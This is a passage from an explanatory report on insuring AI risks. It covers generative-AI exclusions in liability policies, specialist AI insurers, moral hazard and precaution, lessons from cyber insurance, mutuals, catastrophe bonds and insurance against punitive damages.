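In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard wording most of these insurers build on, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (including defamation). *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by April five large insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had applied to use these exclusions or their own versions. By mid-year, 2,369 such exclusions were in force across 49 states.

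State regulators approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI, according to a news report cited in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the think tank CSIS. Approval gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, but AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to do so. In September most insurers still had no wording on AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

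Some of the exclusions are very broad. W.R. Berkley proposed one for any "actual or alleged use" of AI, which might let it refuse a claim merely because the plaintiff alleged that AI was involved. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that the head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

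### Businesses that use AI and companies that build it

These exclusions matter most to ordinary businesses that use AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) found no replacement cover on the regulated standard market in August, which leaves specialist insurers. Armilla covers errors and poor performance by AI systems for up to $25m per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50m. Munich Re agrees a target accuracy with the customer and pays if the system falls below it.

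Even specialist insurers may not cover the failure of a model that many of their customers share. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by AIUC, three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. The report recommends that insurers exclude losses from failures at those providers for now, because one fault could produce claims from thousands of customers.

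A business that suffers such a loss can recover little from the developer. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees paid over the previous twelve months, and other developers offer similar terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. A firm that pays $60,000 a year and loses $3m through a model's error could recover at most $60,000. People who have no contract with the developer are not bound by the limit and can still sue for their full loss.

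Developers need much larger policies than their customers do, and cannot get them. CSIS cites a 2025 report in the *Financial Times* that OpenAI had cover of up to $300m for new AI risks. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing warns that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Its insurance did not pay for all of the $1.5bn copyright settlement either. The existing policies of AI developers almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

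OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered insuring themselves through a captive, an insurance company that the insured firm owns. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some risks. A captive can help a firm set money aside, but no outsider checks the firm's precautions.

A lack of insurance does not weaken deterrence for a developer that can pay its own damages. If OpenAI caused $1bn of harm and had $300m of cover, its owners would still bear the other $700m. Insurance exclusions weaken precaution more among small companies that could not pay, because no insurer then asks how they tested their systems.

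### How insurance changes precaution

Insurance can make firms less careful, but an insurer can offset this moral hazard by charging less for precautions it can check.

In the running example, suppose the developer could pay for a $1bn accident itself but buys full cover because its customers require it. The premium equals the insurer's expected payout. The table shows the developer's premium plus its spending on precaution, with the cheapest choice in bold.

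| Precaution | Insurer can check everything | Insurer can check only basic precaution | Insurer can check nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40m | $40m | **$40m** |
| Basic | $30m | **$30m** | $50m |
| Extended | **$28m** | $38m | $58m |

Without insurance, this developer would choose extended precaution. If its insurer can verify only basic precaution, the developer chooses only basic precaution, because spending another $8m would not lower its premium. If the insurer can verify nothing, the developer takes no precaution.

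The insurer could instead make the developer bear part of each loss. But extended precaution pays for itself only if the developer bears more than $800m of the $1bn, so the policy would have to cover less than $200m. Insured losses affect the developer's choice in the same way as losses a judgment-proof firm could never pay.

Insurers can also refuse to cover a firm until it fixes a problem, inspect the firm during the policy, and pay for research that no single customer would fund. Fire insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity, and car insurers fund a research institute whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design. In one American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer.

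Other results are less encouraging. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence of moral hazard in car insurance. Studies of pollution insurance suggest that it can reduce rare, serious leaks while reducing frequent, small ones only slightly or increasing them.

A liability insurer can also reduce its payments without reducing harm. Suppose a company's customers bring $10m of claims a year. Better engineering would cost $3m and prevent half of them, while better lawyers would cost $1m and defeat half of them. Either would save the insurer $5m in claims, so it prefers the lawyers, who cost $2m less. Strict liability makes the engineering relatively more attractive, because the lawyers can no longer argue that the company was careful.

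### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, is the closest precedent for AI insurance. It also began with small policies for a changing technology about which insurers had little data. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that cyber insurance did little to make companies more secure.

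Insurers relied on long questionnaires that often didn't show whether a company had set up its protections properly. They based most premiums on revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid the same as before. Insurers that wanted more thorough checks risked losing customers to competitors that asked for less.

Cyber insurers also struggled to learn from their own claims. Companies did not have to report most attacks, and the lawyers whom insurers supplied after a breach sometimes kept investigators from recording which safeguards had failed, because victims could use the findings in court. Insurers did not predict the jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums. By reimbursing ransoms, they may have helped finance further attacks.

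Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have since improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously instead of using a yearly form, and they have agreed on some basic requirements, such as two-factor authentication. Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable, but this shows only that insurers charge enough overall, not that their customers suffer fewer breaches. Comparing breaches at similar companies before and after their insurers introduced these requirements would be more convincing.

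Insurers could test AI systems more directly than they tested companies' security. Before selling a policy, they can pay experts to attack a model, then base the premium on how often it fails. But they must still estimate how much those failures would cost, because the test only measures how often they happen.

### When insurers might make frontier developers safer

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* starts from the premise that insurers can improve on a firm's own precautions only if something already makes the firm too careless. It then examines which causes of carelessness apply to frontier AI developers.

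| Cause of too little care | What an insurer could do | Does it apply to frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm cannot pay for the harm | Charge for losses the firm could not pay | To many startups, but not the largest firms |
| Rivals are racing for customers | Hold all of them to a minimum standard | Yes |
| Safety research also helps competitors | Fund it on behalf of all its customers | Yes |
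| One firm's accident hurts the whole industry | Monitor every firm | Yes |
| Founders underestimate rare disasters | Make its own estimate | Probably, especially at startups |
| The firm expects the government to help | Provide emergency relief itself | Uncertain |

Trout had expected inability to pay to be the main problem, but concluded that the other problems matter more. Trout thinks OpenAI and xAI would probably behave much the same if they had to keep $20bn in cash. The strongest evidence that developers neglect rare disasters is indirect. Companies have reportedly rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, and about 70% of machine learning researchers in a survey wanted safety research to get more priority.

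The article predicts that insurance will add little for small errors that annoy customers, because developers already lose business over them. It predicts the largest benefit for rare disasters that harm strangers, provided that policies are large and explicitly cover them. It favours a mutual, the specialised, jointly owned insurer described earlier. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) adds that a mutual could have developers review one another's incidents. Clear, strict liability would also help by leaving less to gain from legal manoeuvres.

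Such cover would be expensive. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the maximum payout for a policy of a few hundred million dollars, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber cover. They would probably not sell policies much above $500m unless the government intervened.

Even then, premiums would have little influence on a developer's most expensive decisions. In the earlier example, delaying a release cost $3bn and lowered the chance of a $1tn accident from 0.8% to 0.4%. An insurer with a $2bn policy would expect to save only $8m from the delay, so it could not offer a discount large enough to change the developer's decision. It would also have little reason to refuse cover if the developer did not delay, since at an 8% premium it would collect $160m and expect to pay only $16m. Insurers are therefore more likely to secure cheap precautions that a developer has overlooked,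 such as another round of testing, than a long delay.

### Whether liability can work without good insurers

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that greater liability would do little to make many AI systems safer. They expect insurers to have too little data, no reliable way to judge a company's precautions, and no agreed list of safeguards to require. A fault in a widely used model could also cost more than insurers can cover. They make an exception for harms such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough for insurers to measure. For most other risks, they prefer laws requiring companies to report incidents and safeguards.

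Trout agrees that reporting would help, but thinks insurers can price rare disasters better than this suggests. In the 1970s nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of running a reactor, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report had estimated one in every 20,000 years. But one good estimate is weak evidence of how well insurers would judge a technology that changes every few months.

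Trout also argues that crude premiums have some value. If an insurer charges more as a developer's system spreads, the developer has a reason to expand more slowly, even if testing the system would not lower the premium. But such a premium does not distinguish careful developers from careless ones, so it discourages some useful releases along with dangerous ones.

Another problem with Schwarcz and Wolff's conclusion is that poor insurance weakens liability mainly for companies that transfer most of their losses to insurers. Frontier developers currently bear most of their own losses, so they have a financial reason to prevent accidents they could afford to pay for, whatever insurers do. Their argument is stronger for small companies with full cover, and for disasters too large for a developer to pay for.

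### Geistfeld's objection to strict liability

Geistfeld warns that strict liability could hurt potential victims by duplicating insurance. Most people already have health insurance or similar cover. If developers must also pay for injuries, their insurers cover many of the same losses again, and customers pay for the extra cover through higher prices.

Suppose an AI product causes $10 of injuries per user each year. Under negligence, nobody can prove a claim, so users' own insurance pays, with $2 of overheads, for a total cost of $12. Strict liability makes the developer spend 50 cents per user on precaution, which reduces injuries to $8. But it also leads to lawsuits, which add $8 if they cost a dollar for every dollar paid to victims. With $1.60 of overheads on users' own insurance, the total rises to $18.10. Strict liability would be worthwhile only if the precaution reduced injuries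 to about $5.20 or less.

One reply is that strict liability makes each claim cheaper because the two sides no longer argue about fault. If legal and other costs fell to 50 cents per dollar, reducing injuries to about $6.70 would be enough. The safety benefit might also be large. Trout notes that American workplace injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after states made employers liable regardless of fault. He credits insurers' inspectors and engineers with the fall, but machines and working practices also changed for other reasons, so liability may account for only part of it.

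Geistfeld's objection is also weaker when victims' own insurance would not cover the harm. Health insurance does not pay for a ruined reputation or a company's lost data, and no one's existing insurance could cover a disaster that caused trillions of dollars of harm. The objection is weaker for bystanders too, because they may benefit from a safer product without paying its higher price.

### Catastrophe bonds

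Investors as a whole have far more capital than insurance companies. Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI developers.

Investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets as collateral. The developer would pay the investors a yearly sum called a coupon. If a defined disaster happened, some or all of the collateral would pay for the harm. Otherwise, the investors would get it back. The money would be available even if the disaster bankrupted the developer.

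The coupon would have to exceed the expected loss, because investors want a reward for taking the risk. If L is the expected yearly loss as a share of the collateral and m is a multiple that reflects this reward, the coupon is

L + mL

The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of four to six, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10m a year, they could support $350m to $500m of collateral in total. The proposal suggests the market might later reach $3bn to $5bn.

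Much depends on the trigger, the event that releases the money.

| Trigger | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | Pays for harm the developer legally caused | Victims may wait years |
| A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining more than a set amount of resources | Pays quickly | The event may not match the actual harm |
| AI losses across the industry pass a set total | No need to decide whose system was at fault | Each developer's own care matters less |

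To encourage precaution, an independent index would rate each developer's safety, and those with worse ratings would pay a higher coupon. On $100m of collateral, a 14% coupon would cost $4m a year more than a 10% coupon. Saving that much might pay for some extra testing, but not for a costly delay.

The price could be more useful as a warning. If investors demanded a higher coupon after a developer announced a new model, officials would learn that people with money at stake thought the model was more dangerous. If nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the risk might be greater than developers had admitted.

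The signal would be hard to interpret, however, because a 12% coupon could mean an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of five, or an expected loss of 4% and a multiple of two. An AI disaster would probably also lower technology share prices, so investors would want extra compensation for the risk of losing money on both at once. Comparing two developers' bonds with the same terms would avoid some of this difficulty.

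The coupon would also depend on how likely the trigger is, which can differ from how likely harm is. If the trigger were a court award, investors would accept a low coupon on a dangerous system whose victims were unlikely to win. They would not ask for a higher coupon to cover the risk of human extinction, because they would not be alive to bear the loss.

### Insurance against punitive damages

American courts disagree about whether people can insure against punitive damages. In *Northwestern National Casualty Co. v. McNulty* (1962), a federal appeals court refused to let a drunk driver pass these damages on to his insurer, since the punishment would then fall on other policyholders. Two years later, Tennessee's highest court allowed it in a similar case, *Lazenby v. Universal Underwriters*, partly because it doubted that losing coverage would make reckless drivers more careful.

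For AI developers, the effect depends on how the insurer sets the premium. In the earlier example of near-miss damages, containment costing $40m a year halved the risk of disaster and reduced the developer's punitive damages from $100m a year to $50m. If an insurer paid those damages for a flat premium, the developer would save nothing by building the containment. If the premium fell by $50m when the developer built it, the incentive would be the same as without insurance. If the insurer could not check whether the containment had been built, building it would be worthwhile only if the developer bore more than 80% of each award itself.

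A complete ban on this insurance would also rule out cover that could make developers more careful. Near-miss awards grow as incidents become rarer, and might reach $10bn. A developer with $1bn in assets would ignore the $9bn it could not pay. Insurance covering only that $9bn would leave the developer's own $1bn at risk, and a premium based on the insured amount would give it a further reason to take care. But a judgment-proof developer would be unlikely to buy this cover voluntarily, so legislators would have to require it as well as allow it.

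The case for banning insurance against an award is much stronger when the developer could easily have avoided the award. If a court added a surcharge because a company had hidden an intrusion, insurance would reduce what the company could lose by hiding the next one. The insurer could not adjust the premium for this, because it would not know about an intrusion its customer had successfully hidden.
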